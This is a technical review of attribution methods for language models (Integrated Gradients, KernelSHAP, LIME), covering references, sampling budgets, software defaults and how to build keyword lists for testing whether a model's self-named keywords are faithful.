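The same property is useful for text that should get no credit. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues left the start-of-sentence and end-of-sentence markers unchanged in the reference. A researcher can do the same with the instructions around a review, and the scores of the review's own words then add up to the whole change in target score. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied which words lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a text as a test instead of real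 use. It used a zero reference and set the scores of the instructions to zero. That also keeps instructions out of the keyword list, but the remaining scores may no longer add up to the change in target score.

### Points on the line that are not words

An embedding halfway between *superb* and the mask token usually doesn't match any word. The model was not trained on such vectors, so its gradient there may poorly reflect how it handles real text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. From the current word, the algorithm picks a nearby word in the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts any number in the anchor's embedding that lies outside the range between the original word's value and the reference's, and repeats from the anchor. The resulting attributions still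 satisfy completeness.

Sanyal and Ren reported that, with a padding reference, their new route gave better results than ordinary Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on short reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. The points on the new route were still not words, as their average distance from the nearest word had shrunk by only about a third. Across the experiments, this distance was only weakly related to the quality of the explanations. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask reference, the straight line used by ordinary Integrated Gradients had the higher comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from compensating for a poor reference.

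The new route also complicates the convergence check, because adding steps makes the route longer instead of finer and the gap grows. Sanyal and Ren had to insert extra points between the existing ones, which cut the gap from 4.9 to 1.9 percent in one test. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another curved route near real words and reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures.

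Enguehard was concerned that Integrated Gradients weakens all the words at once, so a point on the line may represent a sentence with a different meaning or no meaning. Sequential Integrated Gradients changes one word at a time, moving it from the mask token to its real embedding and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. It beat the ordinary method on comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations. The study of agency found an improvement only for texts of up to about ten tokens, at ten times the running time.

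Enguehard notes that completeness holds for each word separately in the sequential method, so a word's score equals the target score of the full text minus the score with that word masked. Computing this takes two forward passes and no gradients. (Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which does not affect their order.) For the film review, the scores add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the redundant words of praise again score zero. Like the substitutes of Doi and colleagues, the method also has an advantage on deletion tests, because it chooses words by masking them.

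### Steps, time and memory

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system, which was highly nonlinear. Among later studies, Enguehard and the study of Phi-3 used 50 steps, and the study of agency used 300. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) ran eight versions of the method, combining 100 or 1,000 steps with a zero or mask reference and a probability or logit as the target. "Integrated Gradients" in a results table can therefore refer to different computations. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report these choices.

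Using more than about 50 steps makes Integrated Gradients more precise but seems to barely improve deletion scores. When Enguehard increased the steps from 50 to 250 on BERT, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. The study of agency also found almost identical deletion scores from 50 steps up, although the gap kept shrinking until about 300.

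Each step of Integrated Gradients takes about as much computation as one run of Input×Gradient. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, explaining 500 long texts with a BERT model took 11 hours with 498 steps per text, compared with 2.5 minutes for the plain gradient. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses Input×Gradient as its main method partly because it takes less computation.

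Integrated Gradients can also require a lot of memory on large models, because a backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer and software often processes many steps at once to save time. The steps are independent, so they can run one after another to reduce memory use. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used Integrated Gradients on small models but left it out for models of 7 billion parameters and more, citing memory constraints. They computed plain gradients on the same large models, so Integrated Gradients would probably have fit too if run one step at a time, though it would have taken many times as long.

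*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. It used 16 steps in total, processed 8 at a time, as a compromise between stability and memory. That is fewer than the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, so results from such runs especially need the convergence check.

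## Computing KernelSHAP and choosing its sampling budget

Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internals, and it runs the model on interpolated word embeddings that don't correspond to real text. KernelSHAP avoids both problems by masking whole words and using only the model's outputs. But it needs many model runs, and with too few, the keyword list depends partly on which masks were randomly sampled.

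### Averaging over every order

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the target score. If we start with every word masked and reveal the words one at a time, a word's marginal contribution is the change in the target score when we reveal it. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

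The five words that count in the film review can appear in 120 orders.

- *Superb* comes before *moving* in half of them and adds 0.6. In the other half *moving* is already there, and *superb* adds nothing. The average is 0.3, and *moving* gets the same.
- *Not* adds nothing while *dull* is still masked, and 0.4 once *dull* is visible. Each case covers half the orders, so the average is 0.2. *Dull* also gets 0.2, by the same reasoning.
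- *Slow* always takes away 0.2.

The values add up to 0.8, the full change in score. Integrated Gradients gave the same values for *superb*, *moving* and *slow*, but split the 0.4 for *not dull* into 0.267 and 0.133. The difference comes from the square on *not*, which doesn't affect Shapley values because they are computed with each word either fully present or fully masked. Keyword tests also remove whole words, so the equal split from Shapley values suits them better.

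Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the average is usually written over coalitions, the subsets of words that are visible at a given moment. For a text of M words,

φᵢ = sum over all coalitions S without word i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words of S come before word i.

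Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that attribution methods should aim for Shapley values. They proved that, among scores that add up to an approximation of the model's output, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores add up exactly to the output for the real input, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition. The proof takes the masking rule as given, much as the proofs for Integrated Gradients take the reference input as given.

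They also asked people to divide credit in small stories. In one, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and the group won $5, one dollar for each question its best member answered correctly. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the results of two other methods. This is evidence that the division seems fair to people who understand the rule, which bears more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

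### From orders to a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, finds the Shapley values by fitting a line instead of going through orders:

1. Choose a target score and decide what will replace a masked word. Record the score of the full text and of the text with every word masked.
2. Draw a random coalition, mask all the other words, and record the score. Repeat until the budget runs out.
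3. Fit a linear regression that predicts each recorded score as a constant plus one coefficient for every word kept.
4. Read off the coefficients as the words' scores.

An ordinary regression would not give Shapley values. The coalitions have to count unequally, with the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of words kept and C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. This weighting function is the "kernel" in the method's name. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all coalitions included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. While preparing the paper they found that economists had already published an equivalent formula.

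Five words give 32 coalitions, of which 30 are partial. The ten that keep one or four words have a weight of 4 / (5 × 1 × 4) = 0.2 each. The twenty that keep two or three have a weight of 4 / (10 × 2 × 3) ≈ 0.067 each. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they show a word's effect almost alone or with almost all the other words present.

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The regression must therefore match their scores exactly, so the constant equals the score of the empty review, 0, and the coefficients add up to 0.8. Software can use these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns, or approximate them with a very large weight. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses a weight of 1,000,000.

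Fitting the regression to all the coalitions of the review gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, as before, but the fit is far from perfect. The regression predicts 0.3 for *superb* alone, where the model gives 0.6, and 0.2 for *not* alone, where the model gives 0. The Shapley values are a compromise between coalitions because the words do not contribute independently.

### How LIME differs

KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a year earlier. Both methods remove random words and fit a weighted linear model to the outputs. But LIME weights each altered text by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ is a width that the user sets. LIME also limits the explanation to a fixed number of words and does not require the scores to add up to the change in output.

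LIME's scores depend heavily on the kernel width. Suppose LIME scores all five words of the film review and its regression includes a constant. With a very narrow kernel, only the full review and the five versions with one word missing influence the scores. Each word's score is then the effect of masking it alone: 0 for *superb* and *moving*, 0.4 for *not* and *dull*, and −0.2 for *slow*. If all 32 coalitions count equally, LIME's scores match KernelSHAP's, but only because the model has no interactions among three or more words. Lundberg and Lee's kernel has no width to choose.

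LIME's best-known text example also shows why an odd-looking keyword list can be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. For one message, LIME's keywords included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But the classifier had good reason to use those words. "Posting", for example, occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

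### Why estimates vary

Each extra word doubles the number of coalitions. A ten-word text has 1,024, a twenty-word text has about a million, and a fifty-word text has about 10¹⁵. For anything longer than a short sentence, KernelSHAP has to sample coalitions, so two runs on the same text can give different scores.

A small sample can reverse a keyword list. Suppose a run on the film review draws only four partial coalitions. The first column below uses the four that contain only one of the words *superb*, *moving*, *not* and *dull*. The second uses the four that leave out only one of them. The last column uses all eight.

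| Word | Each word kept alone | Each word removed | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| moving | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| not | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| dull | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| slow | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two runs have no top keyword in common, yet the attributions in each add up to 0.8. With Integrated Gradients, a wrong sum means there are too few steps. KernelSHAP forces the sum to be right, so the same check can't show whether it used enough samples. A better check is to repeat the run with a different random seed and see whether the top keywords stay the same.

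In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that the error of sampled KernelSHAP shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions, so halving the error takes four times as many model runs. They also derived a formula for the size of the error, which was accurate with 256 samples in an example with four features. Researchers can estimate the quantities in the formula from the same sample that produced the scores, then use them to give each word's score a margin of error. If the margins of the fifth and sixth words overlap widely, the sample does not reliably show which of them belongs in the top five.

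### What the software does by default

The two main Python libraries have very different default budgets. SHAP, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, runs the model 2M + 2,048 times by default for M features. That is enough to try every coalition in a text of up to 11 words. For a 50-word text, the default is 2,148 runs, which cover about two in every trillion possible coalitions.

By default, Captum runs the model 25 times, whatever the length of the text, and two of those runs go to the full and empty coalitions. (The function's description gives the default as 50, but the code sets 25.) For a 50-word text, 25 measurements cannot determine 50 coefficients, so infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, and the set the software returns has little to do with the model. A study that reports Captum's KernelSHAP "with default settings" on texts of this length has a very weak comparison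 method, and a model's own keywords could beat it without being faithful.

Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelSHAP function has selected only ten features by default, so 40 of the words in a 50-word text have no scores to rank them by. This hardly matters for a list of five keywords, but it makes a list of fifteen partly arbitrary.

Captum treats every input number as a separate feature unless the user groups them. Given 50 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, it would score 204,800 features from only 25 runs. Its documentation recommends grouping inputs into a small number of meaningful features, which for keywords means at least one group per word.

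The name "SHAP" in a results table also does not identify the algorithm that produced the scores, because SHAP's general interface offers several ways to estimate Shapley values besides KernelSHAP. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one that divides long texts into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. A useful report of KernelSHAP therefore includes the library and its version, the number of model runs, the units, and any limit on the number of features.

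### Getting more from each run

The simplest remedy for unlucky samples is paired sampling, which takes each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the words it masks. In the table, the coalition containing only *superb* overstates the word's share, and the review without *superb* understates it by the same amount, so the errors cancel when both are sampled.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the cancellation is complete whenever features interact only in pairs. For M features, M − 1 suitably different coalitions and their complements are then enough for exact Shapley values, so five words need eight partial coalitions instead of 30. The film review model meets this condition, but language models generally will not, because meaning can depend on more than two words together, as in "not at all dull". For models with such interactions, Mayer and Wüthrich proved that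 pairing never makes the estimates more variable in large samples, and in their experiments it made the estimates considerably more precise.

Chance repetition can still distort estimates from paired samples. In one of their examples, a model had five features, and KernelSHAP estimated the first feature's value as −0.859 after drawing 100 random pairs, when the true value was −0.815. There are only 15 such pairs, so 100 draws will usually include them all. But standard KernelSHAP weights each coalition by how often it was drawn, and some were drawn more often than they should have been.

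Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe a correction that Olsen and Jullum had proposed for this problem. Instead of counting repetitions, it gives each distinct coalition the weight

p / [ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ ]

where p is the probability of drawing that coalition in one attempt and L is the number of attempts. The denominator is the probability of drawing it at least once. As L grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the weights approach those of the exact method. Combined with paired sampling, the correction matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with only 5 to 50 percent of the coalitions. It changes only the arithmetic after the model runs, so it costs almost nothing.

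Software can also reduce sampling noise by including every coalition of the most heavily weighted sizes and sampling only the rest. SHAP does this, according to Jullum and colleagues. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it combines exact calculation with paired sampling.

Leverage sampling draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage, which is how much the fitted line would move in response to each one's measurement. This makes every coalition size equally likely, whereas standard KernelSHAP favors very small and very large coalitions. On a text of 50 words, standard KernelSHAP uses about 23 percent of its draws on the 100 coalitions that keep or mask a single word. Leverage sampling uses about 4 percent on them, which leaves more draws for the many medium-sized coalitions.

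No fixed rule for drawing coalitions is likely to be best for every model. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that many estimators of Shapley values, including KernelSHAP, share a main source of error, which depends on how they draw coalitions and how well a simpler function approximates the model's output. Their estimator, EASE, uses part of its budget for a trial sample, from which it chooses the sampling rule and the simpler function. It had a lower error than existing estimators for the same number of runs. Their analysis holds for budgets that grow only a little faster than the number of features, so longer texts need more runs, but the budget does not have to double with every added word.

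### Grouping words

Scoring fewer units also takes fewer model runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score a text's sentences first, then split only the most important ones into phrases or words. They use their own variant of LIME and an existing variant of SHAP, and for both they increase the number of altered texts in proportion to the number of units. They report that five or ten altered texts per unit can work well for the LIME variant.

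For an article of 500 words in 25 sentences, at ten runs per unit, scoring every word would take 5,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 250 runs. Splitting the two highest-scoring sentences into their 40 words then leaves 63 units, which take another 630 runs. However, a decisive word never gets its own score if its sentence scores low as a whole, perhaps because another sentence repeats the point.

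Grouping also changes the ranking. If *not dull* is a single unit, the film review has four units and only 16 coalitions, and the phrase gets the whole 0.4. It then ranks above *superb* and *moving*, which get 0.3 each. If *superb, moving* is also a unit, that phrase gets 0.6 and comes first again. All these lists describe the same model correctly, so a comparison with a model's own keywords is fair only if both lists use the same units.

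### What a masked word becomes

A language model cannot read a text with nothing in a word's place unless the text closes up around the gap. Software fills the gap in different ways:

- SHAP uses the tokenizer's mask token if there is one, and otherwise an ellipsis. It can also replace a run of several masked tokens with a single mask.
- Captum sets the masked numbers to zero unless the user chooses something else. If the inputs are token numbers instead of embeddings, zero stands for whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. For BERT that is padding, but for GPT-2 it is an exclamation mark.
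- Monteiro Paes and colleagues delete the unit.

Deleting *not* from the film review leaves "superb, moving, dull but slow", which is readable but expresses a different opinion. Replacing it with an ellipsis gives "superb, moving, … dull but slow", from which a capable model might detect that something is missing. Both methods test the effect of removing the word, but the model may respond differently to them.

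The mask itself can also affect the score. Suppose the film review model associated gaps with careless reviews and lowered its score by 0.3 for each one. Every word would then get an extra 0.3 for filling a gap. *Superb* and *moving* would rise to 0.6, *not* and *dull* to 0.5, and *slow* from −0.2 to 0.1, so the review's only criticism would appear to count in its favor. The ranking of the words would stay the same because the penalty is the same for each. If a run of gaps became a single mask, the penalty would also depend on which neighboring words were missing, and the ranking could change.

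### Words that depend on one another

KernelSHAP masks words as if they were independent, but words in real texts depend on each other. After "Lord of the", for example, the word "Rings" is almost certain. Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for this by scoring a coalition as the model's average output over all plausible ways to fill the gaps, given the remaining words. However, Jullum and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's algorithm fills the gaps without regard to the remaining words.

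Sarpong and Commey distinguish both of these approaches from a third, which replaces every removed feature with the same fixed value. The first two agree only if the features are independent. Text explainers mostly use the third, with a mask token or an ellipsis as the replacement.

Jullum and colleagues favor plausible fillings and wrote the shapr software to estimate them for tabular data. They argue that the simpler approach can mislead when features are strongly dependent, because it runs the model on combinations that were absent from its training data and have little practical relevance. For text, the equivalent would be to have a language model fill each gap many times, which multiplies the number of runs.

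Plausible fillings have a serious drawback for tests of faithfulness, because they can give nonzero values to words that the model doesn't use. The film review model doesn't use *but*, yet a language model given *but* after several words of praise will often fill the next gap with a criticism. Revealing *but* would then lower the average score, and the word would get a negative value although the decision never depended on it. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know what the text as a whole reveals. But a keyword test is meant to find the words the model used, so a fixed replacement seems the better choice, even though it produces stranger texts.

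Those strange texts can make Shapley values misleading. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring. This happens because the calculation also uses points off the ring, where the function's values make the contributions cancel. They designed the function to have this property, so the example is little evidence of how often a trained language model would behave this way. Still, it proves that a score of zero, even on every real input, does not guarantee that a model ignores a feature. Someone can exploit the same weakness to hide what a model relies on. Texts with gaps also cause problems when researchers score keyword lists by deleting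 words.

### Closed models and the price of many runs

KernelSHAP works on closed models because it needs only their outputs, but researchers pay for every run of a commercial model. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens. With an input of 1,000 tokens and the 5,000 samples that LIME typically uses, one explanation costs about $12.50. They used 1,000 samples for KernelSHAP in their experiments. At the same input length and price, that would cost $2.50 per text, or $2,500 for a test set of 1,000 texts.

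They suggest computing the explanation on a cheaper model instead. For film reviews, LIME explanations from the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 predicted GPT-4o's decisions on altered texts 97 percent as well as explanations from GPT-4o itself. On multiple-choice questions, explanations from the smallest Qwen model reached only 64 percent. KernelSHAP explanations computed on DeepSeek V3 were poor for other models and for DeepSeek V3 itself, because its probabilities varied widely from one altered text to the next. Some explanations computed on other models predicted DeepSeek V3's decisions better than its own did.

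A substitute model may be good enough for a user who wants a rough idea of what matters in a text. But as with gradients, it is a poor basis for testing another model's keywords. If GPT-4o's keywords differ from a list computed on Qwen, the two models may simply rely on different words to reach the same decisions.

Some closed models return only text, without probabilities. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the similarity between each new answer and the original as the target score. For a classification, the target can be 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes.

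For the film review, this cruder target gives *superb* and *moving* 0.467 each, *not* and *dull* 0.05 each, and *slow* −0.033. The top two words are unchanged, but *not* and *dull* lose most of their credit. They affect the label in only one of the 32 coalitions, the one containing only those two words. A sample without that coalition provides no evidence that either word matters, so KernelSHAP may need a larger sampling budget for a model that returns only labels than for one that also returns probabilities.

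## Turning attribution scores into keyword lists that can be compared

The four attribution methods produce numbers, while a model asked for its reasons produces a few words. To compare them, researchers turn the numbers into a list of words in four steps, and the choice at each step can change the list.

### Step 1: One number per token

A gradient method gives each token a vector, which researchers reduce to a single score. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Word A has the gradient (0.3, −0.4) and the embedding (2, 1), and word B has the gradient (0.2, 0.1) and the embedding (−1, 1).

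| Reduction | Word A | Word B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| L2 norm (length of the vector) | 0.5 | 0.22 | A |
| Sum | −0.1 | 0.3 | B |
| Mean | −0.05 | 0.15 | B |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0.2 | −0.1 | A |

Both norms lose the sign, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against the decision. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, left gradient norms out of a study with human users partly for this reason. The sum and the mean keep a sign, but it only shows whether the target score would rise if every number in the embedding grew by the same tiny amount, which doesn't correspond to any change in the word's meaning. Only the dot product (Input×Gradient) has a sign that estimates whether the word supports the decision.

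The choice between the L2 norm and the mean can greatly change how precisely gradient scores identify important words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* planted words in the training data that gave away the label, then checked whether attribution methods found them. In one test on film reviews, the gradient had a precision of 0.95 with the L2 norm and 0.28 with the mean. On toxic comments, the mean did better, at 0.59 against 0.37 for the L2 norm. Atanasova et al. (2020) took the sensible precaution of running their gradient methods with both reductions in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*.

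The supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* points out that adding up the numbers preserves completeness for Integrated Gradients. But Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) used the L2 norm even for Integrated Gradients when they studied gender bias in translation in *Inseq*. On the film review, a norm would change the score for *slow* from −0.2 to 0.2, and the scores would add up to 1.2 instead of 0.8. KernelSHAP doesn't need this step because it gives each unit a single number.

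### Step 2: Whole words from word pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, "Explanation" becomes "Expl" and "anation". To score the whole word, researchers can add the pieces' scores, average them or take the largest. If a word has three pieces with a score of 0.1 each, adding gives it 0.3, so it ranks above a one-piece word with a score of 0.2. Averaging or taking the largest gives it 0.1, so it ranks below that word.

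Adding the scores of a word's pieces suits Integrated Gradients because it preserves completeness. With saliency, each extra piece can only raise the total, so adding favors rare words, which tokenizers tend to split more. Taking the average or the largest score seems safer for saliency. A cruder option is to keep only the first piece's score, as Sarti and colleagues did for Turkish job titles of several tokens.

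With a norm, the order of the first two steps also matters. Suppose a word's two pieces have gradients (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4). Each has a length of 0.5, so adding the lengths gives 1.0. Adding the vectors first gives (0, 0), which has a length of 0, so the word appears not to matter.

KernelSHAP needs no merging if the software masks whole words. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, warn against masking single tokens. In a sentence about someone who lives in "Palm Coast, FL", masking only "Palm" leaves an unlikely name for a city in Florida, and the model may react to the odd name. Captum lets users choose words, phrases or whole sentences as the units to mask.

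Both lists also need the same definition of a word. The Out-of-Distribution study split texts at spaces before tokenizing them, which makes it easy to tell which tokens belong to the same word. On the film review, that rule would leave a comma attached to "superb", so it would not match "superb" in a model's answer until someone strips the punctuation.

### Step 3: Words that count against the decision

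In the film review, *slow* lowers the score for "positive". Whether it can be a keyword depends on what the list under test should contain. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked models for words that "show evidence for" the class. A comparison with such a list should rank words from the highest signed score down, which puts *slow* last. If a model is asked instead which words most influenced the decision, *slow* is a reasonable answer, and ranking by absolute value is fairer. Saliency scores have no sign, so they allow only the ranking by absolute value.

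Sometimes a score's sign shows which class a word supports rather than whether it supports the model's decision. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score words from −1 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive. When the model classifies a review as negative, the words that support that decision have scores below zero, so the signs must be reversed before the top words are selected.

### Step 4: The same length, with ties broken at random

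Removing more words usually changes the output more, so a longer list has an unfair advantage in deletion tests. For each text, the attribution list should have as many words as the list the model returned, which may be shorter than the researcher requested. Brandl and Eberle, for example, asked for "a maximum of" a certain number of words.

Suppose the model that classified the film review named *superb* and *dull* as keywords. The table shows the lists to compare with that answer, and the lists to use if the model had named three words instead. Words are ranked by signed score wherever a method provides one.

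| Method | Two keywords | Three keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | not, dull | not, dull, slow |
| Input×Gradient | not, dull | not, dull, and one of superb, moving and but |
| Integrated Gradients | superb, moving | superb, moving, not |
| KernelSHAP | superb, moving | superb, moving, and either not or dull |

With two keywords, the model's answer shares one word with every list. With three, saliency adds *slow*, while Input×Gradient has three words tied at zero for third place. A random draw to break the tie can pick *but*, a word the model ignores. One draw can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is, so it's worth averaging the results over several draws.

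Ties are even more common when a language model writes the scores. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the reviews averaged 18 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.7 different values per review when it scored the words before classifying.

Tests that delete words one at a time also need the words to be in order, but a plain keyword list has no order. Randl and colleagues ordered the words at random. Brandl and Eberle also tried a greedy order, which started with the words whose masking most reduced the model's preference for its answer. The greedy order gives keyword lists an advantage because it uses the test itself to sort them, which was not done for the attribution lists in the same comparison.

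### Asking a model for its keywords

How researchers ask for keywords determines how many they get and whether they can find those words in the text. The number can vary with the text's length or stay fixed. Huang and colleagues asked for about one word in five. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) first varied the number with length for Persian texts that express emotions. Many short texts had more influential words than this rule allowed, so the researchers asked for five words every time, accepting that some keywords for the shortest texts would be uninformative.

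They also required each keyword to match a word in the text exactly. Without this rule, a model might answer "boring" for a review that says "dull", and there would be nothing to delete. Fewer than 1 percent of the outputs broke the required format, and the researchers discarded those texts. A study with more failures should report them, because a model may also give poor explanations for the texts on which it cannot follow the format.

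An exact match can still be ambiguous if the word occurs twice. Randl and colleagues used the first occurrence. However, attribution methods score each occurrence separately and may give the second a higher score, and deleting only one leaves the other in the model's input. Treating all occurrences of a word as one unit in both lists avoids the problem.

Asking for single words also breaks up phrases. For the film review, a model may list only *dull* from the phrase *not dull*, which looks like a criticism. Asking for phrases would fix this, provided the attribution methods score phrases too.

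Asking for keywords before the decision complicates the deletion test. If someone masks *superb* in the review but leaves the model's earlier answer "superb, dull" in the conversation, the model can still read the word. The model therefore has to write new keywords for each altered review, as it did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

### Why a new prompt means a new model

A language model's output depends on its weights and on everything in its context, including the instructions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the same weights with a different prompt are in effect a different model. In their experiment, ChatGPT classified 92 of 100 film reviews correctly when it only had to classify them, but only 80 when it first had to name the most important words, so its classification changed for at least 12 reviews.

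Attributions computed with a short prompt such as "Positive or negative?" may therefore explain a different decision from the one the model explained. The attribution run, the request for keywords and the deletion test should all use the same instructions for the decision. If the opening instructions ask for keywords, that request is part of the context for the decision and has to stay in every run, even when the keywords aren't needed. A request in a later message can't affect the decision, because the model has already made it.

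Mehrazar and colleagues used different instructions for the full and masked texts. With the full text, they told the model that it would classify the emotion and list influential words. With the masked text, they told it that a placeholder had replaced some influential words and that it should take this into account. A changed decision could therefore be due to the missing words, the new instructions, or both. Running the full text with the second set of instructions would show how much the wording contributes.

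### Which output token to explain

For a chat model, the target score has to come from the part of the answer that expresses the decision. Researchers make this easier by restricting the answer. Brandl and Eberle had models start with the letter of an option, and Mehrazar and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 5. The target is then the score of that letter or digit. If a model instead writes "This review is positive", the target should be the score of "positive" given "This review is". Explaining the whole sentence would also credit input words that affected its phrasing.

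A contrastive target is the score of the chosen token minus the score of an alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the foil. For the film review, that is

target = z(positive) − z(negative)

where z is the logit of each answer. Saliency and Input×Gradient use the gradient of this difference, and Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP can use the difference as their target in the same way.

Yin and Neubig illustrate the idea with the text "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually score the last word highest, here *from*, because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That does not explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. When the foil is "crying", *dog* supports "barking", and when the foil is "walking", *stop* does.

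They also tested the approach on sentences where a grammatical rule determines the next word, such as "themselves" after "Many teenagers were helping". Contrastive attributions generally ranked the word that triggers the rule (here *teenagers*) higher than ordinary attributions did, and ordinary attributions did not always beat random scores. The test assumes that the models followed the rules of grammar, which is likely but not certain. The improvement was usually larger when the triggering word was further from the end of the text. This matters for classification prompts because instructions often come between the review and the answer.

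With two answers, the contrastive target is the same as the log-odds, so it also avoids the weakness of single logits that Srinivas and Fleuret identified. With six emotions, the researcher has to choose a foil, and the keywords for "anger, not hatred" may differ from those for "anger, not happiness". If the model has simply explained why it answered "anger", the log-odds of anger against all the other emotions are a better match for that explanation.

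### Keeping instructions off the list

If the model could choose keywords only from the review, the attribution list should exclude words from the instructions. Otherwise those words can fill the list, because attribution methods often give high scores to formatting tokens. Brandl and Eberle found this with the marker that opens the text. With KernelSHAP, researchers can leave the instructions unmasked throughout, which also requires fewer model runs.

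The same principle applies to punctuation and words such as *the*. They should stay in the ranking if the model is allowed to name them, but if the request rules them out, they should be removed from every list, including the random ones.

### Control lists

Attribution lists are not enough on their own, because they can be poor too. Three simple controls help to interpret a result.

**Random words** show how well a list of the same length does by chance. The six-word film review has 15 possible pairs of words, and masking changes the decision for only one of them, *superb* and *moving*. A random pair would therefore succeed about 7 percent of the time. Yin and Neubig included random scores in their comparisons, as did Atanasova and colleagues.

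**Human-marked words** show whether the model's keywords reveal more than a reader would guess. If the keywords score no better than words that people picked without seeing the model, the model may simply be naming words that sound important. Mehrazar and colleagues gave 25 Persian speakers translated versions of the models' instructions, so the people and the models both listed five words. Existing annotations are harder to match in length. In the datasets that Atanasova and colleagues used, people had marked an average of 56 of the 835 tokens in a film review, but about 10 of the 20 tokens in a tweet. Deleting half a tweet will often change the model's decision regardless of which half is deleted, so such annotations are a fair control only for keyword lists of similar length.

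**Single-word deletion**, also called occlusion or feature ablation, scores each word by how much the target score falls when only that word is removed. It takes one model run per word plus one for the full text, and it works on closed models. For the film review, it gives the keywords *not* and *dull*, as do the two simple gradient methods. If KernelSHAP does no better than this control after hundreds of runs, it may need more samples, or the words in those texts may contribute almost independently.

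### What the software does

*Captum* computes all four attributions. According to Miglani and colleagues, it can combine the numbers in each embedding into one score per token, treat several words as one unit, and replace a masked word with text the user chooses, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". By default it explains the model's most likely answer as a whole. If the user supplies a target such as "positive", it uses the log probability of that text instead.

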